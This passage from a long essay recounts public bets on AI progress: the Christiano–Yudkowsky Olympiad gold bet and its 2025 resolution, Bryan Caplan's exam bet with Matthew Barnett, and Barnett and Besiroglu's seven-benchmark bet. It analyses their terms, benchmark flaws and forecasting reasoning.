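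Christiano's reason for moving was that gold would suggest that sociology and engineering effort limit AI progress more than the slow growth in model size does. But he also listed large parts of the dispute that the bet would barely test. It provided little evidence about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It also didn't test whether progress is smooth in competitive fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He called it mostly a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

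He said that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would shift his belief in the same direction, but by less. He did not say how much less, and by July 2025 he had also seen three more years of AI development, so nobody could work out his new belief from the 2022 numbers alone.

### What would count as gold

The post described an AI "made before the IMO" that could win gold under the Grand Challenge's time controls. Yudkowsky had said that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He chose this wording because the Grand Challenge required developers to release their program as open source before the first day of the contest, which he considered a foolish obstacle unrelated to what AI could do. But his wording also set a later deadline, so an AI that a company finished in October 2025 could meet his terms but not Christiano's.

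The difference mattered to people trading on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on Manifold, where users bet mostly play money. The question would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader complained that this rule favored YES because it required only one man's agreement. The same trader called the end-of-year deadline "nuts", because solutions to the Olympiad problems appear online almost the next day and any model from that autumn would probably have seen them. When someone asked Yudkowsky how he would rule on unclear cases, he replied that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled and "hopefully write that up".

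Manifold also ran a version with cash prizes, but voided it in December 2024. A user who asked why was told on Manifold that the criteria were not good enough for a cash-prize market and that this one had been "sweepified in haste". The play-money version continued with the same criteria. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* shows that some of these problems were easy to avoid. The two sides in that bet, one of them Michael Vassar, dropped the open-source condition and named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as judge in advance.

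In early 2025, traders began to argue about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, if its developer confirmed that it had never seen them. Christiano answered on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. By early June, when *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to them, he had posted much longer rules for his own concession:

- The AI could write formal proofs, which a computer can check, or proofs in ordinary language like a contestant's. It could draft many candidates but had to submit one. Partial credit would not count.
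- It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. If a company reported nothing about running time and its system seemed to need enormous computation, Christiano would assume that it had taken too long.
- The software, the computers and the choice of settings all had to be in place before the contest, and nobody could adjust them after seeing the problems.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. It could, however, divide its computing power among a hundred approaches if the system itself chose the answer, and a hundred separate companies could each try once.
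- Companies could grade their own proofs, as long as the result looked defensible.

These rules seem fair and settle most of the traders' concerns. But they came more than three years after the forecasts, and only one of the bettors wrote them. Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wrote on Manifold that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on that basis, but that they "just weren't predicting the same event".

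### Five problems out of six

On Saturday, July 19, 2025, three days after the contest's second session, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Google DeepMind announced its own result on Monday, July 21. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models had solved the same five problems and scored 35 out of 42. Neither solved problem 6, and their score was exactly the threshold for gold.

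According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former Olympiad medalists independently graded each of its model's proofs and then reached a unanimous verdict. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Both models wrote in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' time limits. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions.

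*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reprints a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao about AI results like these. Tao asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets the team work together, submits only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraws the team if nobody succeeds. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold with some of these changes. He said he would not comment on any AI result whose developers had not disclosed their methods before the contest.

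Mowshowitz accepted the objection but thought it mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of this help. He is probably right about the bet, because Christiano's rules allowed a system to explore many approaches at once and did not require companies to disclose that they had failed. Tao's point matters much more to someone who wants to know how reliable the models were or how much computing power a gold medal took, because neither company disclosed enough to answer those questions.

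### How the bet settled

The Manifold market stood at around 85% early in the year, fell to about 45% by July, and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market later resolved YES "with Paul confirming". This is secondhand evidence that Christiano conceded, but it fits the rules he had posted. Both announcements came within a week of the contest, the period in which he had promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt. Yudkowsky does not seem to have published the account he had hoped to write.

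Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which in 2025 was problem 6, and none did. His definition of the hardest problem had already mattered at the 2024 Olympiad, where Google's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. Under his definition, however, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, while problem 6 was in algebra. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, and the combined system needed up to three days for some of its answers. Mowshowitz had this split in mind when he called the bet's result "not super clear cut". Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no credit for his forecast.

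Other bets on the same contest ended differently, so a person could correctly predict that AI would reach gold in 2025 and still lose money on it. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on July 29 because the winning models were internal. A trader pointed to a paper that reported gold-level answers from a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the market's creator replied that the paper's researchers had given the model hints. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists a real-money question, with about $1 million in trading, that relied on the Grand Challenge or a separate AI prize to certify a winner. In its latest listed trades, a share in "No" cost 99.9 cents.

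### Whether the medal was news

Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" in its forecast before the contest. The cutoff for gold depends on how human contestants do, and the problems that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. A former jury member for a similar contest warned Christiano about this in 2022. In the 2015 contest, for example, a program with specialized methods for geometry and equations might have scored 35 points without being able to attempt the hardest problem.

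The 2025 problems were unusual too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team (and not the Edwin Chen who graded Alexander's bet):

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Both companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
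| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The five solved problems were easier than the hardest ones AI had already solved, while the sixth was far harder than any of them. The result is therefore consistent with AI having made either no progress on harder problems since the spring or a good deal.

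Epoch AI also read the proofs. Trying different values, especially prime numbers, is the obvious approach to Problem 3, and it worked. Problem 1, the easiest for people, was harder for the models, which needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen explains in a sentence. No publicly available model had solved it in an independent test. The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and none of the five had a logical gap, although no program could check proofs written in ordinary language.

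The analysis is convincing about the problems, but the result surprised Epoch AI more than the title suggests. Before the contest, Epoch gave AlphaProof, the specialized system, a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. It gave only a 5% chance that a general language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Two language models then solved problem 3. Epoch's analyst, Greg Burnham, noted that more than 15% of the contestants had also solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years, but he admitted that he had not expected language models to become this good at proofs so soon. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he too thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely" when he joined the company.

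Epoch AI also judged the medal against what people knew in June 2025, whereas Christiano had judged it against what he knew in February 2022. Most of the surprise came between those dates. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Christiano wrote in 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He partly blamed his low forecast on a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are, and on Yudkowsky having picked the prediction he most disagreed with.

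This makes the medal better evidence that AI was improving fast than that it improves in jumps. One system fell a point short of gold in 2024, and two scored exactly at the threshold in 2025. That progress looks fairly smooth, even allowing for the days of extra time in 2024. The two companies also reached gold in the same week by somewhat different methods, as one would expect in a crowded field. But OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the result relied on an idea few people believed in and surprised many of the company's researchers, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. On balance, somebody who believed in a smooth takeoff could have accepted the result by expecting faster but still smooth progress, and Christiano's planned move to 50% now looks too large.

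### From contest problems to research

Several mathematicians doubted in July 2025 that Olympiad success would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College said that when he arrived at university with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Litt, of the University of Toronto, noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He named obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but expected many of them to be overcome within his career.

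One of Litt's papers is 94 pages long. For work of that length, the reliability that Epoch AI noticed may matter more than the difficulty of the five solved problems, because a proof fails if any step does. OpenAI said at the time that its methods were general and would extend beyond contests. Outsiders could not check this claim in July 2025, for the reason Tao gave, and the bet's payout did not depend on it.

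## The bet on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet in January 2023 that AI would not get A's on his exams. He wrote and marked the exams himself, whereas neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky wrote the Olympiad problems or marked the proofs.

Caplan's friends had praised ChatGPT for weeks, and his colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested it on the fall 2022 midterm from his labor economics course. He predicted a C-, the grade he usually gives students who repeat slogans without understanding much. It scored 31 out of 100, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

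The D impressed Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI who took the skeptical side of another AI bet and lost. Barnett pointed out in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, a program usually couldn't produce a coherent answer to an economics question. He challenged Caplan to bet on whether AI would keep doing badly.

### Base rates and the terms

Caplan's theory relied on a base rate, the frequency of something across a class of cases, rather than on an account of how AI works. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and doubted that AI was an exception. One reader objected that anybody who follows this rule will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every important technology until it is obvious.

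The objection works only against someone who considers nothing but the base rate. A Bayesian would start with odds of 1 to 19 that AI is an exception, and evidence 19 times as likely if AI is an exception as if it isn't would make the odds even. But the base rate doesn't determine what would count as such evidence, so Caplan had to make the auxiliary assumption that a disappointing technology would also do badly on his midterms.

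Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students. Barnett wins if it earns an A- or better on at least five.

Each man bet $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance. The terms do not specify whether Caplan, if he loses, must return that payment as well as pay his own $500. He presumably must, because Barnett gets his $500 back if they call the bet off, and a win should be worth more than that. On this reading, both men break even if Barnett has a 50% chance of winning.

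Five A's out of six is a demanding target. If an AI has the same chance p of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, Barnett wins with probability

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

Caplan later wrote that an even mix of A's and B's by 2029 would not have surprised him. With p at 50%, the formula gives Barnett about an 11% chance, so even odds looked very good for Caplan.

### From a D to an A

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, ran it on the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett had also run GPT-4 on the exam and graded the answers himself, trying to imitate what he called Caplan's nitpicky style.

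| Question (maximum marks) | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, separate run graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and labor demand (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing of mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
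| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (60 or more is an A) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Caplan's first explanation was that GPT-4 might have learned the answers in training, since he had posted the whole exam online in January with his suggested answers. Friends assured him that the model had no new training data. GPT-4's answers also make copying unlikely, because it marked the statements about licensing and credit markets as false, while both are true in Caplan's posted key.

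To check further, Caplan gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course on economic problems and public policies, for which he had written no earlier exams. Caplan (2023) reported on April 3 in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

This exam tests the contamination theory much better than the retake did. If GPT-4 had memorized the January post, it should have done well on the old midterm and fallen back toward a D on the new one. If it had become better at economics, it should have done well on both.

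The new exam was also a better test than the bet guarantees, because the terms don't exclude exams that the AI has already seen. The six most recent midterms in 2029 may have been online for years, and a model that Barnett picks in 2028 could have trained on them. Only Barnett can challenge an exam, and he has no reason to do so if his AI has seen the answers. Caplan can protect himself by keeping his exams private, but he has published both midterms he gave to GPT-4, with answers.

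GPT-4 could still have drawn on remembered text when answering a new exam. Two of the six questions asked for Caplan's own views, one of them about a named essay, and GPT-4 may well have been trained on his writing. It scored 25 out of 30 on those two questions and 49 out of 60 on the rest, or about 82%, the same as its overall percentage. Knowing Caplan's opinions may still have helped on the other questions. GPT-4's lowest mark, 10 out of 15, was on whether an effective altruist (someone who tries to do the most good per dollar) should fund a universal basic income. Caplan took off points partly because the answer didn't describe a trial as a way to convince the policy's supporters that it is misguided. One reader said Caplan was docking points for disagreeing with his politics.

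### Caplan as his own judge

Caplan admitted after the first test that his grading was not double-blind and that readers could suspect him of bias against AI. His reputation gives Barnett some protection. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) describes a public inventory of more than twenty bets over nearly two decades, so an unfair ruling over $500 could deter future opponents. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, an opponent who had not heard from Caplan after their bet ended wondered whether he was hiding a loss, but immediately dismissed the idea. Caplan had won and got the end date wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later accepted a bet on economic growth whose outcome also depends on Caplan's judgment. Caplan acknowledged in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that this made him "the judge in my own case".

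Caplan also publishes the questions, his key, the AI's answers and a reason for each mark, so outsiders can check his grading. Barnett's grading is a useful comparison, although he marked answers from a different run. In both runs, GPT-4 wrongly suggested that a lower real minimum wage might raise the demand for low-skilled labor. (Employers hire more people at a lower wage, but the demand curve doesn't move.) Caplan, who was betting against AI, gave the higher mark on this question. He called the answer in his run almost perfect and gave it 17 out of 20. Barnett gave the answer in his run 8, partly because it also made the long-run effects sound entirely bad.

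Barnett has a limited right of appeal. He can take a complaint to Tabarrok or another economist whom both men accept. Tabarrok is unlikely to favor Caplan, since he was the one who told Caplan that AI could beat their students. But Tabarrok can't change a grade. He can only throw out an exam and replace it with Caplan's next most recent midterm, which Caplan would also grade. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet ends and Barnett only gets his money back. If Caplan dies before he can grade anything, his heirs keep Barnett's $500.

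The terms also don't prevent Caplan from writing harder exams. A reader of his blog, Bet On It, suggested more complex questions that GPT would do badly on, because they might show which students really understood the concepts. Caplan could follow this advice for good teaching reasons and also improve his chances of winning. Blind grading, with the AI's answers typed up and mixed in with the students', would not protect Barnett against harder questions.

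### Landsburg's exam

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, already wrote exams of this kind. On April 5, 2023, two days after Caplan announced the top score on his new midterm, Landsburg posted GPT-4's answers to nine questions from recent finals in his second-year course. His exam also had 90 points, and he gave GPT-4 four of them in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), on his blog The Big Questions.

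In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. You like both equally and want to buy whichever is better for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear, because competition is efficient and monopoly is not. Landsburg's answer is the apple, because a competitive price equals the cost of producing one more pear, while a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple. If both sell for $1, the pear uses up $1 of resources and the apple perhaps 60 cents, so buying the apple leaves society richer.

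Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024) that Landsburg's questions are not technically hard, but that the answer a student would get from reading the textbook is almost certainly wrong. On Caplan's midterms, an answer with the right main idea usually earned more than half the marks, and 60% was enough for an A on the first midterm. GPT-4 could reproduce the textbook material in both cases, but Landsburg gave almost no credit for that.

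Landsburg's original answer key also contains a mistake. In one question, a town's grocery stores merge into a monopoly, and students must work out how many of its twenty families leave. The key says four. With the equations he gave GPT-4, the price of groceries rises from $2 to $7.50 a pound, and each family loses about $45 a month in consumer surplus, the value it gets from groceries beyond what it pays for them. That loss exceeds the $25 a month that any family would pay at most for housing in the town, so all twenty should leave if the monopoly ignores the effect on the town's population, as in the version for his students. Landsburg acknowledged an arithmetic error in the price and said he never penalizes students for such slips. GPT-4 still deserved its zero, because it used the competitive price for the monopoly and then wrote that it lacked the information to answer. But if a bet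 had depended on this question, the loser could reasonably have disputed the key.

Caplan's theory applied to Landsburg's exam as much as to his own. Someone who had made the same bet on Landsburg's finals would have felt vindicated in the week when Caplan was preparing to lose. They would have had little reason to worry a year later, when Tabarrok tried some of the questions on Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model from Anthropic. It answered the fruit question and one about airport noise correctly only after hints. The bettor's advantage might not have lasted until 2029. Econlib describes a different trick question that a small OpenAI model got wrong, and several readers reported that OpenAI's o1 answered it correctly.

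### No concession yet

Caplan does not seem to have conceded or paid. In March 2023 he refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and said that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. The next month, in the Guardian interview *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he would probably lose. The interviewer suggested that an AI had already earned the five A's, but Caplan had reported only two exams, both of which GPT-4 had passed. That summer, Caplan wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023) that Barnett "seems likely to beat me".

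Caplan is entitled to wait. In 2008 he bet that no major country would leave the European Union by 2020, and after the Brexit vote of 2016 he seemed likely to lose. But Britain did not formally leave until thirty days after he had won. Barnett also has a reason to wait, because his AI gets only one attempt at each exam and later models should be better.

A test by law professors gives Caplan a little hope. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that they graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in 2025, and it earned grades from A+ to B. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 2026, it did not do noticeably better and may have done worse. Law exams are a different task, but Caplan would win if AI got just two B's on his midterms.

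Caplan changed his mind by much more than Christiano or Yudkowsky had at stake. An even mix of A's and B's would have given Barnett an 11% chance of winning. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan's estimate implied 85–90%. The odds therefore rose by a factor of 46 to 73, or about six bits, and he made most of this change before giving GPT-4 the new exam.

"Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in March, though he also called the software the exception that proves the rule. The two remarks are consistent, because if 95% of heavily promoted technologies disappoint, 5% do not, and a single success is no evidence against the figure. GPT-4's grades instead undermined his decision to treat AI as a typical case.

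Caplan soon returned to base rates, telling the Guardian that even impressive inventions usually take much longer than people expect to affect the economy. His examples were the telephone, electricity and the internet. In January he had grouped AI with technologies that disappoint, but by April he was grouping it with ones that succeed slowly. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different forecasts, and a forecaster can't use a base rate to decide which class AI belongs in.

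Caplan's second bet with Barnett relies on the newer comparison. Caplan pays $2,000 worth of stock, at July 2023 prices, if the world economy grows by more than 30% over its previous peak in any single year by 2043. Otherwise Barnett pays $500 worth. Caplan expects shortages, regulation and slow building permits to prevent such growth. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year", although Barnett needs growth of only a little over 30% to win.

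Caplan (April 2026) wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He still scoffed at the idea that AI would cause human extinction, and had just bet more money against it.

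## The bet on a list of benchmarks

Matthew Barnett was betting on rapid AI progress when he challenged Caplan in early 2023, but nine months earlier he had bet against it. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI forecaster, had offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected dangerously capable AI within a few years.

They were answering a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. Published in April after a week of impressive new papers, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gave a probability of more than 30% that we were "in the crunch-time section of a short-timelines world". (Timelines are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.) In that world, AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years. The post urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to campaign among AI experts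 for limits on computing power. Its writer retracted this appeal the day after Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI.

### The terms

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud companies' prices. Self-driving projects do not count.
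- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS, with one attempt at each.
- An AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by the criteria Christiano had posted for his bet with Yudkowsky.
- A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher and puts the dishes in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1% and in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
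- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if at most one of these happened by the deadline. They offered even odds for January 1, 2026, and 3:1 odds in their favor for January 1, 2030. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 against their $500. To break even on average, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning the first bet and a 25% chance of winning the second. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the second, but at those odds he could still consider it a good bet.

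Several readers complained that these odds did not contradict the post. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 need not give a 75% chance that two of the milestones will be reached by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely than AGI. This argument is reasonable for the exams but less so for the physical tasks. One reader noted that an AGI might become dictator of every country and still be unable to wash dishes. The original post's writer thought only MMLU and APPS were likely in the world they had imagined, though the two mathematics milestones were also plausible.

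### Two out of seven

A list seems fairer than a single benchmark because any one test can turn out to be broken or much easier than expected. If the skeptics lose only when two milestones are reached, they cannot lose because of one bad test. Barnett also wanted terms that would suit people with different ideas of how AI would develop. He thought benchmark scores were fairly neutral because even someone who expected AI to have almost no economic effect before AGI would expect high scores to come first.

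But two of the seven milestones can be likely to happen even when each one is unlikely. Suppose the milestones are independent and each has a 20% chance. The chance that none happens is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or about 37%. That leaves a 42% chance of two or more. If each milestone has a 23% chance, the skeptics are slightly more likely to lose than to win, even though they would probably win a bet against any single milestone.

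The milestones were not independent, however. Four of them depended on how well AI models could answer questions, solve problems or write programs, and a fifth was about the money and computing power that companies would spend on training. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which case each milestone has a 65% chance, and a 75% chance of slow progress, in which case each has a 5% chance. Each milestone still has a 20% chance overall. But two or more now happen with probability

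0.25 × 0.991 + 0.75 × 0.044 ≈ 0.28

The shared cause makes the skeptics safer in this example because the successes tend to come together, and many of them are wasted on a bet that two would already have decided. It has the opposite effect when each milestone is a long shot. With a 10% chance of fast progress, a 41% chance for each milestone if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow, each milestone has a 5% chance overall:

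| Chance of each milestone | Chance of two or more if independent | Chance of two or more with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 42% | 28% |

A bettor who multiplies the separate chances can therefore get a result that is too high or too low. The shared cause also makes early news more informative. In the 20% example, if a model reaches the MATH score, the chance that at least one of the other six milestones will follow is 86%, compared with 74% if the milestones were independent.

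### Conceding at zero

The first big news came in June 2022, when Google announced that its Minerva model had scored more than 50% on MATH. The previous best published score was 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each.

He had also downloaded the problems and looked through them for the first time. Many were routine, and some were simple enough for Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, to solve. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model, so part of the jump reflected what newer models could already do. One reader who expected to beat him offered a second bet, with a harder benchmark in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset.

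By November 2022 he expected to lose. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said that his timelines had been too long and that he "wasn't thinking very carefully about the milestones". If he had extrapolated the existing trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The computing power used in the largest training runs, for example, was doubling about every six months, which would multiply it by 128 in three and a half years.

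After GPT-4's release in March 2023, a reader announced that the MMLU milestone had been met. Barnett asked whether OpenAI had published a score for every subject, since an average above 80% was not enough. Another reader thought that a planned £900 million British supercomputer might soon meet the $1 billion condition. The short version of that condition mentions hardware costing $1 billion, but Barnett pointed to the detailed criteria, which are based on the cost of a single training run. He was right on both points, but said he was thinking of conceding anyway because he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

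Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, Besiroglu conceded on December 23, and both paid. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the option to return it if events unexpectedly turned out in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor.

Caplan refused to concede to Barnett that same month, when he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%. If Barnett and Besiroglu had a 10% chance of winning the 2026 bet, they would have lost $400 on average by waiting and $500 by paying at once, so conceding early would have cost them about $100. That is a modest amount to pay to avoid almost three years of arguments about supercomputers. But because the concession came early, the payment shows what Barnett expected rather than what AI had done.

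### The list on January 1, 2026

No AI system had met any of the seven milestones when either man conceded. By the 2026 deadline, two had clearly happened:

| Milestone | At both concessions in 2023 | January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU above 80% on every subject | Not met | Apparently not met |
| $1 billion or 10³⁰ operations | Not met | Depends on cloud prices |
| MATH above 90% | Not met | Met in September 2024 |
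| APPS above 80% | Not met | No published result found near 80% |
| Olympiad gold | Not met | Met in July 2025 |
| Dishwasher robot | Not met | No known qualifying demonstration |
| Tesla self-driving | Not met | No known qualifying report |

When Besiroglu conceded, models were still far from the score the bet required on MATH. Google's *Gemini* (2023) compared leading models and reported a best score of 53.2%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then reported 94.8% for its o1 model. The bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and a reader cited a paper that found signs of such contamination in MATH, since models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Others replied that new numbers can make a problem harder, and that GPT and Claude models had shown little sign of memorization on a similar test of easier problems.

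The Olympiad gold was the second success, so Barnett and Besiroglu lost both bets in July 2025 under their literal terms. Google's winning model also did well on newly written problems outside the contest. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that expert graders gave it 61.1% on these, compared with 69.0% on problems from a US contest. But both companies' models scored exactly the minimum for gold. If each had scored one mark lower, the 2026 bet could have depended on the price of renting computer chips.

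Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of what the bet required. Grok 4 came much closer to the bet's alternative threshold of $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $2 per chip-hour. But the bet priced chip time at the lowest rate charged by Google, Microsoft or Amazon. At $4.07 an hour, the training would have cost $1 billion, but the bettors had set the threshold in 2022 dollars, so the rate would have to be somewhat higher to meet it. Barnett later called the choice of 2022 dollars careless.

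The MMLU milestone was also affected by errors in the test itself. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% by OpenAI's account and 82.4% when Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested it with standard prompts. But it scored only about 60% on virology, as did the best models of 2024. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 of the virology questions and found errors in 57, including 33 where the answer key was wrong. A model that knew every correct answer would therefore score at most about 67% on that sample. To get above 80%, it would have to repeat many of the key's mistakes, most easily by memorizing them, which the bet's rules treated as cheating. When Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors, several models scored above 90%.

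APPS had the opposite fault. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes a benchmark that runs each program on test cases and has 1,000 competition-level problems in its test set. But the test cases often accept incorrect programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) noted this a month before the bet, and Barnett missed it. The milestone should have been easier than it looked, yet published scores stayed low. The best competition-level result in a survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), is 23.3%, and the best method compared in *SEMAG* (2026) reached 34.8%. Both results used older GPT-4 models, and the survey reports newer models mainly on other tests. Barnett had said in 2022 that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on his benchmarks, and this seems to be roughly what happened with APPS.

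Despite these problems, gold medals and MATH scores settled the bet correctly, which shows an advantage of using a list. If the bettors had chosen only MMLU or only APPS, the skeptics could have won because of the wording even though AI models had improved greatly.

### Benchmarks and advanced AI

Barnett had always distinguished between good benchmark scores and AI that transforms the world, and he expected models to pass every test on the list well before AGI. In a comment after his concession, he said that his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had also moved, from about 2070 to 2047.

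He had explained the second change in December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake ruins the answer, but using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was a much weaker barrier. He had also underestimated the returns to scale and how quickly companies might increase their training budgets. He now expected regulation to delay AI's effects by three to ten years instead of twenty.

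Barnett's loss doesn't mean he should accept the original post's forecast of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, although a reader argued that it does. The skeptics could easily lose even if transformative AI was still decades away, as Barnett recognized when he called the bet a bad one "even on medium-to-long timeline views". Suppose someone who expected such AI around 2070, but had studied the trends, gave the skeptics an 80% chance of losing, while someone who expected it by 2030 gave them a 95% chance. The skeptics' loss would then favor the earlier date by a factor of only 1.19, or about a quarter of a bit of evidence.

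So the loss mainly showed that Barnett was wrong about benchmarks. He had also been wrong about whether language models could reason, which is more important and to which the MATH and Olympiad results are directly relevant. But he had changed his mind about reasoning before either result, mostly because of his own experience with ChatGPT. The bet's physical milestones would have tested a different part of his skepticism. In his retrospective he still thought he had been fundamentally right about the dishwasher, but he regretted the Tesla condition, because he had been aiming for roughly human performance and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

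Barnett and Besiroglu, who had bet that no more than one of the seven milestones would happen by 2026, missed by one. Some readers' forecasts were further off. One reader, who worked with robots and broadly agreed with Barnett and Besiroglu, predicted that none would happen by 2026 but declined to bet. Another expected all seven by 2024.

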